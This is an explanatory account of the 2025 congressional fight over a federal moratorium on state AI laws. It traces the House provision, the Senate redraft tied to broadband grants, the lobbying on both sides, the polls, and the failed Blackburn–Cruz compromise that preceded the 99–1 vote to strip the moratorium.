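# The Senate's 99–1 vote against a federal moratorium on state AI laws

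## The House ban on state AI laws and the Senate version tied to broadband money

On July 1, 2025, the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill a provision that would have kept states from enforcing many of their laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the provision, voted to strike it, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

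The provision was an attempt at preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress has often preempted state law to spare an industry fifty different sets of rules. But it had passed no general law on AI, so there were no federal rules to replace the state ones. The provision's sponsors proposed a moratorium, which would suspend state AI laws for a period of years, whether or not Congress wrote its own law in that time.

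### Origins of the proposal

Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, who in 2024 called for a "learning period" before governments regulated AI. On April 3, 2025, he proposed it to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose working group on data privacy had asked for comments. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) counted more than 900 AI-related bills in the states by the end of March, against 743 in all of 2024, and argued that the cost of complying with a patchwork of them would fall hardest on small firms. He would have preferred outright preemption of state rules that burden interstate business, but doubted Congress could agree on a federal framework. He said a temporary freeze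 would let companies experiment and give lawmakers time to find out which problems needed rules.

He cited two precedents, but neither is a close match. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped state and local governments from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce and internet access, but taxes are a narrow and familiar kind of law. A 2004 law on commercial space launches restricted federal regulators of human spaceflight, not states.

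Thierer wanted to freeze new AI-specific rules at every level of government, including federal, while older laws continued to apply to AI. The later House text bound only states and localities and did not distinguish between new and old laws.

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea publicly on May 8, 2025, at a hearing with four technology executives. In his opening statement, he praised Congress for a "10-year internet tax moratorium" in 1998 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The original moratorium ran for three years (The Washington Times, 2024), and Congress later made it permanent. In his last question, Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year learning period for the states "or some form of federal preemption". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that a single, light federal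 approach sounded great. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD asked for an "aligned federal approach", and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave agreed with both. Brad Smith of Microsoft was the most supportive. He liked the idea of giving the country time, and wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and on reviews of AI systems before release. All four witnesses assumed there would be federal rules of some kind, which the moratorium did not supply.

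Three days later, on Sunday, May 11, the Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a ten-year ban as part of the committee's share of the budget bill, according to *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, failed to remove it during the drafting session that week. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, also failed in the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of House debate. On May 22 the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. Taxes and spending had drawn far more attention than the moratorium, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, so the vote is weak evidence of what individual members thought about AI.

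### Section 43201 as the House passed it

The moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*. Subsections (a) and (b) would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) would have barred every state and locality, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Because the ban covered only enforcement, legislatures could still have passed AI laws, and existing ones would have stayed on the books, unenforceable until the ten years ended. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether states could later punish violations committed during the ban.

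The definitions covered much more than chatbots. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system was any computational process that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to materially influence or replace a human decision. The process could be built on ordinary statistical modeling or data analytics, so an insurer's pricing formula could qualify without using machine learning.

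Two kinds of law escaped. The first exception had three conditions, and a law had to satisfy all of them, because the drafters joined them with "and":

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to clear the way for AI, either by removing legal obstacles or by streamlining things like permits, zoning and procurement.
- It could impose no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard, a documentation duty or civil liability. Requirements under federal law were allowed, as were those under a generally applicable law that treated AI in the same way as other systems with comparable functions.
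- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

The second exception covered any provision of a law "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty.

The committee's May 11 draft had referred only to laws "regulating" AI. Before the floor vote, Republicans added that second exception, for criminal penalties, along with the phrase about interstate commerce and the longer string of verbs. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were needed to address enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material and preserve criminal penalties for abuses of AI. The interstate commerce phrase probably changed little, since companies sell nearly all commercial AI across state lines. The criminal exception mattered more, as three hypothetical state laws show.

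Under the ban, a state could not have enforced a law that fined businesses for failing to tell customers they were talking to a chatbot. Such a law regulates an AI system, and neither exception covers it. It fails the first condition of the first exception because its purpose is to inform consumers, not to speed up adoption, and it fails the second condition because it imposes a duty on AI alone. The second exception does not apply because the fine is civil.

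If the legislature kept the same rule but made a violation a misdemeanor, the criminal exception would apply and prosecutors could bring cases. If the statute carried both a criminal penalty and a civil fine, people could still dispute whether the words "to the extent that" preserved the civil fine. The exception also gave states an odd incentive to preserve mild disclosure rules by making the punishment harsher.

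The third law is an ordinary fraud statute, with civil penalties, that never mentions AI. A state wants to use it against a company whose chatbot deceives customers. The bill did not make clear whether the state could. It mentioned generally applicable laws only in the second of the three conditions, and a fraud statute fails the first because its purpose is not to promote AI. The statute would have survived only if a court held that such a law does not "regulate" AI at all. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium in committee, read the bill that way and told colleagues that states would be free to enforce consumer protection laws that do not single out AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was less sure. Discussing the committee draft in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), she called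 it reasonable to think that general privacy laws would survive, but risky to count on courts to agree when the moratorium was so sweeping. Obernolte's reading of the bill's verbs is more natural, but a company facing a fraud suit would have had a respectable argument against it. The sponsors could have removed the doubt by adding a separate exception for general laws.

The ban was unusually broad, even for a deregulatory law. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, compared it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which also removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. That law preempted state control of airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left in place state laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses. The closest match in breadth Bullock had found was the federal law on medical devices, which bars states from adding their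 own requirements but comes with a complex federal system of regulation.

### The Byrd rule and the Senate redraft

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority. Most other legislation needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. The Byrd rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no budget effect, or if their budget effect is merely incidental to their policy purpose. Any senator may object to a provision on this ground. The presiding officer then decides the objection on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules. Waiving the Byrd rule takes 60 votes.

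A plain ban on enforcing state laws was easy to challenge because it neither spent nor raised federal money. Obernolte tried to answer this objection during the committee session, arguing that the section's purpose was to spend $500 million on federal computer systems and that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of doing so. The link was weak, since a state law on chatbots does not stop the Commerce Department from replacing its old software.

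On June 5 Cruz released a version that dropped the money for federal computers and attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created BEAD, a $42.45 billion grant program for high-speed internet, in the 2021 infrastructure law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. Cruz's text added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and made compliance with the moratorium a condition of funding. A committee aide told reporters that the Byrd rule had prompted the change, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*. Cruz could then present the moratorium as a condition on federal spending.

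The Senate redraft combined a funding condition with a moratorium in nearly the same words as the House version. In the wording that the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, analyzed, subsection (p) barred NTIA from legally committing BEAD money to any state that didn't comply with subsection (q). Subsection (q), which *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* reproduced, was the moratorium. It applied to every "eligible entity", the BEAD statute's term for a state or territory that can apply for grants, so on its face it bound states whether or not they took the money.

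On June 21 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule. Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on the blog Inside Global Tech, called this a surprise and thought that the tie to federal spending had helped. MacDonough's advice meant that a simple majority could pass the moratorium or vote it out, and several Republicans had already objected to it.

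Cruz kept revising the text. By June 23 Axios (2025) had seen a version that called the moratorium a "temporary pause", and the Commerce Committee published it on June 25. The pause still lasted ten years; the five-year version came later. The new text set aside $25 million of the $500 million for NTIA to negotiate master service agreements, which are standing purchase terms, with suppliers of AI infrastructure. It also narrowed subsection (q) to states that receive newly obligated money, and it dealt with the problem of the fraud statute. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, a participating state could keep enforcing "tech-neutral" laws, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property.

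### How much broadband money was at stake

The revision left unclear how much money a state would risk by enforcing its AI laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, said it applied to the entire $42.45 billion. If Cruz was right, a state could turn down its share of a fairly small grant and regulate as it pleased, but almost no state could afford to do that if Cantwell was right.

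NTIA first obligates BEAD money to a state, which then commits it to subgrantees, mostly internet providers, that build the networks. By June 2025 NTIA had obligated the original $42.45 billion to the states, but the states had committed none of it to providers, according to Cantwell's staff memo on the bill.

Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* used Utah as an example. NTIA had obligated $317 million to the state, which already had a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. On Cantwell's reading, even if Utah wanted none of the new $500 million, the bill would require it to certify that it complied with the pause. Until it did, subsection (p) would stop it from passing any of the $317 million on to internet providers, because (p) applied to money obligated for spending by subgrantees and Utah had not yet committed its funds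 to them. If Utah kept enforcing its disclosure law, NTIA could deobligate (withdraw) the $317 million, then offer it back with the AI condition attached. If Utah refused, the money could go only to states that had agreed to the pause.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, agreed with Cantwell about the total at risk, but for a different reason. In *The AI Moratorium*, they read subsections (p) and (q) much as Cruz did, as binding only states that accepted new money. But an addition to subsection (g), the part of the BEAD statute on withdrawing grants, would have let the Commerce Department deobligate "grant funds" from any state out of compliance with the pause, no matter when the state had received them or from which appropriation. A state that took even a small part of the $500 million, and later turned out to have broken the pause by accident,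 could therefore lose its whole BEAD award.

On this reading, Utah would have been safer than Cantwell claimed if it had declined the new money, since (q) would not have bound it. It would still have faced some risk, because the department can also withdraw BEAD grants for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poor performance or wasteful spending. If the department had done so, any new award of the same money would have counted as a new obligation and carried the AI condition. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Axios that the most important feature of the text was that the administration could rescind grants and restart them only for states that agreed to the pause.

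Cruz's committee answered on June 25 that a state had to accept the pause "if-and only if" it chose to take a share of the $500 million, and that the pause was "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". His office added, in a reply to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025), that the government had already obligated all the older BEAD funds and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition applied only to the unobligated $500 million. This is a fair answer on subsection (p), which governed new commitments of money. It does not answer the objection to the power to deobligate funds in subsection (g), because the government can deobligate only money it has already obligated.

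Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have held that power, made Cruz's case harder to argue. In a post the same day, he praised the bill for "creating a single national standard for AI" and ending the chaos of fifty different state laws. A voluntary program worth 1.2 percent of BEAD could do that only if nearly every state signed up. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Cantwell pointed to the post as a sign of what the administration intended.

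Both senators were arguing about what the Commerce Department might do with its grants, but Bullock and Arnold raised the possibility that private companies could enforce the pause themselves. Subsection (q) flatly prohibited a state that met its terms from enforcing laws regulating AI. It gave the department no discretion over this, and nothing in the bill or the BEAD statute made the loss of grant money the only remedy. Courts have read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing private parties to sue to stop a state from enforcing a preempted law. The lawyers cited the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* and concluded that AI companies could "probably" do the same. A company might then have persuaded a court to block the AI laws of a state that had accepted the money, even if the Commerce Department did not want to act. Returning the money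 might not have helped if the court treated the prohibition as separate from the grant.

MacDonough advised on the provision again on June 26 and 27, and Cruz amended it once more. On June 30, while the Senate was voting on amendments to the budget bill, Cantwell said the latest text could still make all $42.45 billion conditional on the pause, and Cruz still denied it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

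## Who lobbied for the moratorium and who opposed it

While Cruz and Cantwell argued over broadband grants, lobbyists and advocates were trying to persuade the Republican senators who could keep the moratorium in the budget bill or remove it. The big technology companies wanted to keep it but mostly let trade associations speak for them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025).

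### Companies, investors and officials in favor

On June 18, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that lobbyists for companies including Amazon and Google were pressing the Senate for a ten-year ban. According to PYMNTS's summary of the report, *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied for the proposal on behalf of members that include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. A week later, Bloomberg Government described the ban as a top priority for Meta and for venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. What the companies spent on it is not public, because firms that lobby Congress disclose only a quarterly total for all issues.

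A few people from the industry spoke publicly. Fred Humphries, a Microsoft vice president, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". On June 25 Palmer Luckey, founder of the defense technology company Anduril, used X to urge Republicans not to drop the moratorium, and the investor Marc Andreessen shared posts supporting it.

Sam Altman's support for the moratorium is less clear, because he spoke before the House committee had published its text. At the May 8 hearing, he welcomed a single federal approach. He said it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of regulations, according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*. Lima-Strong reported that he also said making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", so he probably had very light federal rules in mind.

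Business associations were more direct in statements that Cruz's staff collected in late June for the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* release. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and local chambers endorsed a ten-year moratorium outright. The National Retail Federation wanted to pause enforcement of both existing and future laws. The National Association of Manufacturers praised Cruz and the Trump administration for trying to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". Cruz's staff also quoted the Information Technology Industry Council, but only on the $500 million for AI infrastructure and the need for a predictable national framework.

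Two White House advisers also backed the idea. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, called the moratorium the "correct small government position", and Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, said a patchwork of state rules had "significant downsides". Bloomberg Government reported that both men had also praised a ban in private. A spokesperson for Kratsios's office said the office had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill.

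### The case for a pause and the replies to it

The argument about fifty sets of rules is strongest for laws on how companies build AI. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a strict law in California can change the product people use in Ohio. Large companies can pay lawyers to keep track of the different state laws. The American Innovators Network, which lobbied for the moratorium on behalf of startups, said small firms could not, and that state rules had become "a complete barrier to entry".

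Opponents replied that most state laws do not reach that far. A company can comply with Utah's disclosure law, for example, by adding a notice. Thierer's count of more than 900 state bills does not measure the burden, because most bills never pass. Bloomberg Government put the number of laws enacted over several years in the dozens. This reply works well against a ban on all state AI laws, but less well against a ban only on rules for model developers.

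Supporters also said that state laws would help China. Cruz opened the May hearing by comparing the United States with Europe. He said that the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger because of technology and shale gas and oil. He credited light regulation for the technology. The comparison is weak evidence for a moratorium, since American technology companies grew while states were free to regulate them in most respects. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an industry-aligned group, told The Texas Tribune that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Opponents did not deny that there was a race. A coalition that included the advocacy group Demand Progress answered that people adopt a new technology faster when they trust it, and that holding companies liable for harm builds trust. Neither side offered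 much evidence about how much any state law had slowed or sped up a particular company.

The third argument was constitutional. AI services cross state lines, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. Cruz said Congress had passed the 1998 internet tax moratorium so that state laws would not "balkanize" online trade. But according to an essay in Lawfare, the House ban was "likely at odds with the 10th Amendment", which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

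Congress can pass national rules for AI companies and override state rules that conflict with them, but the House text contained no such national rules. This was a problem because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that a federal law can preempt state law only if it regulates private parties, and that Congress may not give orders to states. Supporters had a decent answer. The Court said in the same case that the Airline Deregulation Act gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules, and the moratorium could be read as giving AI companies a similar right. Cruz's redraft made the question less pressing because it relied on grant conditions, which Congress has wide power to set.

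Supporters argued for a pause in state regulation, not a permanent absence of AI rules. The Consumer Technology Association said a pause would give Congress "the space" to write a national framework, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it a way to get regulation right rather than fast. But the bill did not require Congress to write one during the pause. A ten-year pause would also have removed one of the industry's main reasons to want a federal law, which is to escape state laws.

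### Attorneys general, legislators and governors

State officials objected almost as soon as the House committee published its draft. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, complaining mainly that the bill would wipe out state protections without replacing them, "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI". The National Consumer Law Center (2025) pointed out in a letter that month that many attorneys general wanted to bring AI cases under their states' laws, and that the moratorium would stop them.

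On June 3, state legislators from all 50 states sent Congress a letter opposing the moratorium. The 260 signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative in South Carolina, and Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in South Dakota's senate, led the effort. The legislators wrote that a freeze would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states". They argued that states respond to new problems faster than Congress, and that Congress had a poor record on privacy and social media. The Transparency Coalition, one of several advocacy groups that organized the letter, published long extracts in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The signers were a small share of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so the even split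 between the parties is more significant than their number.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. On June 26, NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published a letter of "strong opposition" to the moratorium on behalf of states, cities and counties.

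A day later, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors sent a letter asking Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson to strip out the provision. This letter was probably the hardest for Senate Republicans to ignore. The governors of both men's home states, South Dakota and Louisiana, signed it. All 17 supported the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. They objected to losing laws their states had already passed, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, while they waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They also complained that Congress was "burying" the change in a budget bill without a proper public debate.

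The governors described the provision as a flat ten-year ban, although Cruz had by then made it a condition for receiving broadband money. They were either working from the House version or did not believe states would have a real choice. Greg Abbott of Texas, Cruz's home state, did not sign, though he had just approved a sweeping state AI law.

### Parents, musicians, safety advocates and the populist right

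Child-safety groups made an emotional case against the moratorium. In May, Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media and technology, led a coalition of 77 organizations against the House text. Opponents often cited Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. According to the complaint, he had spent weeks talking to one of the company's chatbots.

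Whether the ban would have blocked lawsuits like Garcia's was a serious legal question. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned fact sheet on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, makes the fullest argument that it would have. It addresses the House committee's draft, which listed "civil liability" among the requirements states could not place on AI, and notes that the Supreme Court has treated lawsuits for damages as a form of regulation. The draft did spare general laws that applied in the same way to other technology with "comparable functions", but the fact sheet argues that AI often replaces a person, so there may be no comparable technology. This is a good objection to the drafting. The fact sheet's claim that a company could program its cars to speed through school zones and escape state traffic law is much harder to believe, because a speed limit applies to every car.

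For musicians, the law at stake was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists from unauthorized AI clones of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress could not stop states from protecting people, including her own state's "vibrant creative community". Cruz's committee replied that its revised text preserved state laws on a person's likeness. Consumer groups wanted to protect more laws. Branch, in *Stop AI Preemption*, a briefing for the consumer group Public Citizen, cited a Kentucky requirement for human oversight of state benefit systems and state rules on auditing hiring software for bias. Branch called the House's exception for criminal penalties "no real win" because people mostly use civil law to hold companies to account.

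People worried about more powerful AI objected instead that ten years was far too long. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made this case in The New York Times in early June. He called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, as Quartz reported. He found the motives behind it "understandable", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, since many people feared a patchwork of inconsistent laws. He wanted Congress and the White House to write a federal transparency standard for AI companies. Without any federal plan, he said, the country would get "the worst of both worlds". The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, took the fear of AI "going rogue" to conservative audiences. It planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax that quoted past warnings from conservative politicians, including Cruz.

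The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, combined several of these objections. Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, argued that the definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to cover the feeds of TikTok and Instagram. If so, the ban could have reached laws in at least 12 states that require parental consent or age checks for children on social media. Those laws did not concern chatbots, and several came from Republican states. Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide, gave the opposition a large populist audience. On June 24, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, promised on Bannon's podcast to remove the moratorium from the bill.

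These groups would have struggled to agree on a federal AI law. Cochrane was willing to let Congress block strict rules like California's and Colorado's, which he thought harmed small developers. Branch wanted floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "room for a debate" about overriding some state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time. The moratorium offered no federal standard, so they could all oppose it without settling what the standard should be.

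### What the polls asked

Both sides had polls that seemed to show the public agreed with them. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposed the moratorium, reported one in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). In a YouGov survey on June 18, it asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they were for or against a law in Congress that "would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Of those who answered, 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent were in favor and 27 percent were not sure.

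Two weeks earlier, by contrast, 71 percent of respondents to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) had chosen "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" over "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". TechNet, a technology trade association, paid Morning Consult to question 2,065 registered voters on June 3 and 4. When the interviewers asked again after presenting statements about China, struggling startups and the more than 1,000 AI bills in the states, 76 percent chose the national policy.

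The institute's question was closer to the actual proposal, but the word "block" encourages people to answer no, and the question gave no reason why anyone might want such a law. It also left out the broadband condition. TechNet's question had a bigger flaw, because the moratorium did not include a national policy, and TechNet's survey had no question about suspending state laws without one. Respondents also could not choose both state and federal rules. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported a survey that did cover this, in which 73 percent of voters wanted both. Common Sense Media was campaigning against the moratorium, but its result is consistent with the other two. Most people seem to have liked the idea of national rules but not of stopping the states.

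### Republican objectors in Congress

By the last week of June, Cruz faced opposition from fellow Republicans. Blackburn and Hawley had both vowed to strip the moratorium from the bill, and on June 25 Blackburn sent Thune a letter opposing it, which Hawley also signed. Rand Paul of Kentucky told The Texas Tribune he would support an amendment to remove it. Rick Scott of Florida wanted to let states "innovate". John Cornyn, the other senator from Texas, worried about the effect on his state's new AI law, but he also doubted that Congress could write rules that kept up with the technology.

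The position of Ron Johnson of Wisconsin was less clear. The Texas Tribune counted him among the most ardent opponents, but he told Bloomberg Government only that a decade "might be a little long". A shorter moratorium could have resolved that objection. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, they needed only four Republicans to join them.

The moratorium also put the bill at risk in the House, which had passed it by a single vote and would have to approve any Senate changes. On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and one of Trump's best-known supporters, announced that she had voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium. In a post that day, quoted by the Washington Examiner, she wrote that if the bill came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it, "I will not vote for it". At a House hearing on AI two days later, she said she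 had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security" and called the moratorium "a pause for 10 years in federalism", according to MeriTalk.

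## The five-year compromise, its collapse and the 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn planned to force a vote on removing the moratorium. Cruz needed nearly every Republican vote, so he spent the weekend negotiating with her. On Sunday, June 29, they agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt some of the state laws she cared about. Blackburn then dropped her plan, Axios reported.

Blackburn mainly wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers voice clones, and state laws on children's online safety. She was a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would make technology companies take steps to keep harmful material, such as posts about eating disorders, away from children. Congress had not passed it, so she wanted states to be able to act in the meantime. She did not object to preemption itself. In her statement on the deal, she said she looked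 forward to passing the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law, and the next day she described such bills as "federally preemptive legislation".

### The text of the deal

The senators filed their agreement that Sunday as amendment 2602, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full. The five-year pause would have begun when the bill became law. It would still have applied only to states that took money from the new $500 million fund, and the amendment did not settle the dispute over older broadband grants.

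Cruz's text of June 25 had already let participating states enforce laws that did not single out AI. The amendment listed examples of these "generally applicable" laws:

- laws on unfair or deceptive business practices
- laws on children's online safety and on child sexual abuse material
- rights of publicity, which let people control the commercial use of their identity, and other protections for a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness"
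- common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case, such as those on negligence

The amendment added a condition after the list. The exemption covered a law that "may address, without undue or disproportionate burden", AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in order to "reasonably effectuate" the law's broader purposes. The amendment did not define an undue burden or specify what a burden had to be disproportionate to.

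The Blackburn–Cruz text also lacked the House bill's exception for criminal penalties. That exception would have let a state prosecute people under a law written specifically against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, however heavily the law burdened AI companies. Without it, the same law would have had to meet the new condition.

### The burden condition and the ELVIS Act

Suppose Tennessee had accepted the federal money and then tried to enforce the ELVIS Act against a company whose app clones singers' voices. The act restricts what people can do with AI, so the pause would have blocked enforcement unless an exemption applied. The exemption for laws protecting a person's voice seems to fit, but the company could have argued that the exemption covered only laws that do not burden AI disproportionately, and that almost all of the ELVIS Act's burden falls on AI.

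Bullock and Arnold published this argument at 9:55 that Sunday night. They thought the most likely outcome was that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect "would not be protected". Their reading depended partly on the comma between the last item in the list of examples, "or a body of common law", and the burden condition. They argued that the comma makes the condition more naturally apply to every item on the list, whereas without it the condition might apply only to common law. They added that testing only common law for a disproportionate burden on AI would have little point, since common law is general by nature. A statute aimed at voice cloning is much more likely to fail such a test.

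Tennessee would have had some good answers. Bullock and Arnold conceded that courts struggle with qualifiers at the end of a list. A judge might also have been reluctant to conclude that Congress had listed voice protection as an exemption but denied that exemption to the best-known such law. And "disproportionate" could mean out of proportion to the harm a law prevents, rather than heavier than the burden on other technologies, in which case even a law aimed specifically at AI could qualify for the exemption.

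So the ELVIS Act might have survived, but probably only after a lawsuit. Bullock and Arnold also noted that the condition could weaken exemptions that had no such condition in Cruz's previous draft. State laws on facial recognition and data protection, for example, might apply to every company but still burden AI most.

The R Street Institute, Thierer's think tank, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws and that the new wording just named a few of them. It denied that there was a large loophole and predicted instead that states would stretch the exemption to regulate AI "without calling it such". It also warned that adding ever more specific exemptions tends to end in political deadlock.

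The prediction about states is plausible. Tennessee could have rewritten the ELVIS Act to cover every way of imitating a voice, including human impersonators, which would have given it a much stronger claim to the exemption. But Bullock and Arnold had the better argument on the question that mattered to Blackburn, because the institute did not explain how the existing act would meet the burden condition, or why the senators needed that condition if they only meant to clarify the old text.

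### The backlash and Blackburn's withdrawal

Opponents criticized the burden condition on Monday, June 30, as the Senate began voting on amendments to the budget bill. Cantwell's staff collected their statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Many came from people the deal was supposed to satisfy. Songwriters of North America said the provision "remains far too tech industry-friendly". Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the new language without its input. On his program, Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis described a "semi-truck sized" loophole for technology companies.

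Some groups preferred the old text. The AFL-CIO, the country's main labor federation, called the amendment "dangerously worse" because companies could use the burden condition even against long-standing common law on fraud or negligence. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) made a similar complaint. Their concern about scope was reasonable, but a five-year pause would have done less harm than a ten-year one to any law that both versions blocked. A coalition of more than 130 organizations went further and said states would have to "prove" that their laws met the condition. The amendment did not specify who would have to prove this in court.

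The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), which represents more than 240 national organizations, told senators that it would count their votes on amendment 2602 in its ratings of them. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed their own amendment to remove the whole provision.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, less than 24 hours after making it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her office told Axios that she now supported removing the provision. Cruz was still hopeful, telling Punchbowl News that "the night is young", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's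 *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*.

He gave his account of the collapse on the Senate floor early on Tuesday. He said Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" when they spoke the night before, and that it would have passed easily if "the other side" had not backed out. He blamed "outside interests", naming China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, Mayor Karen Bass of Los Angeles, the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, and transgender and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to impose "woke AI".

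Outside pressure probably did end the deal. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also traced Blackburn's reversal to groups that seized on the loophole. But Cruz's list is a poor guide to who changed her mind. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) pointed out that he omitted the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the moratorium. In her reply to Cruz, Blackburn regretted that they had not found a compromise to protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general, and she also cited House members' concerns. A conservative from Tennessee had much more reason to listen to these officials, and to songwriters, than to Newsom or Weingarten.

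### Amendment 2814

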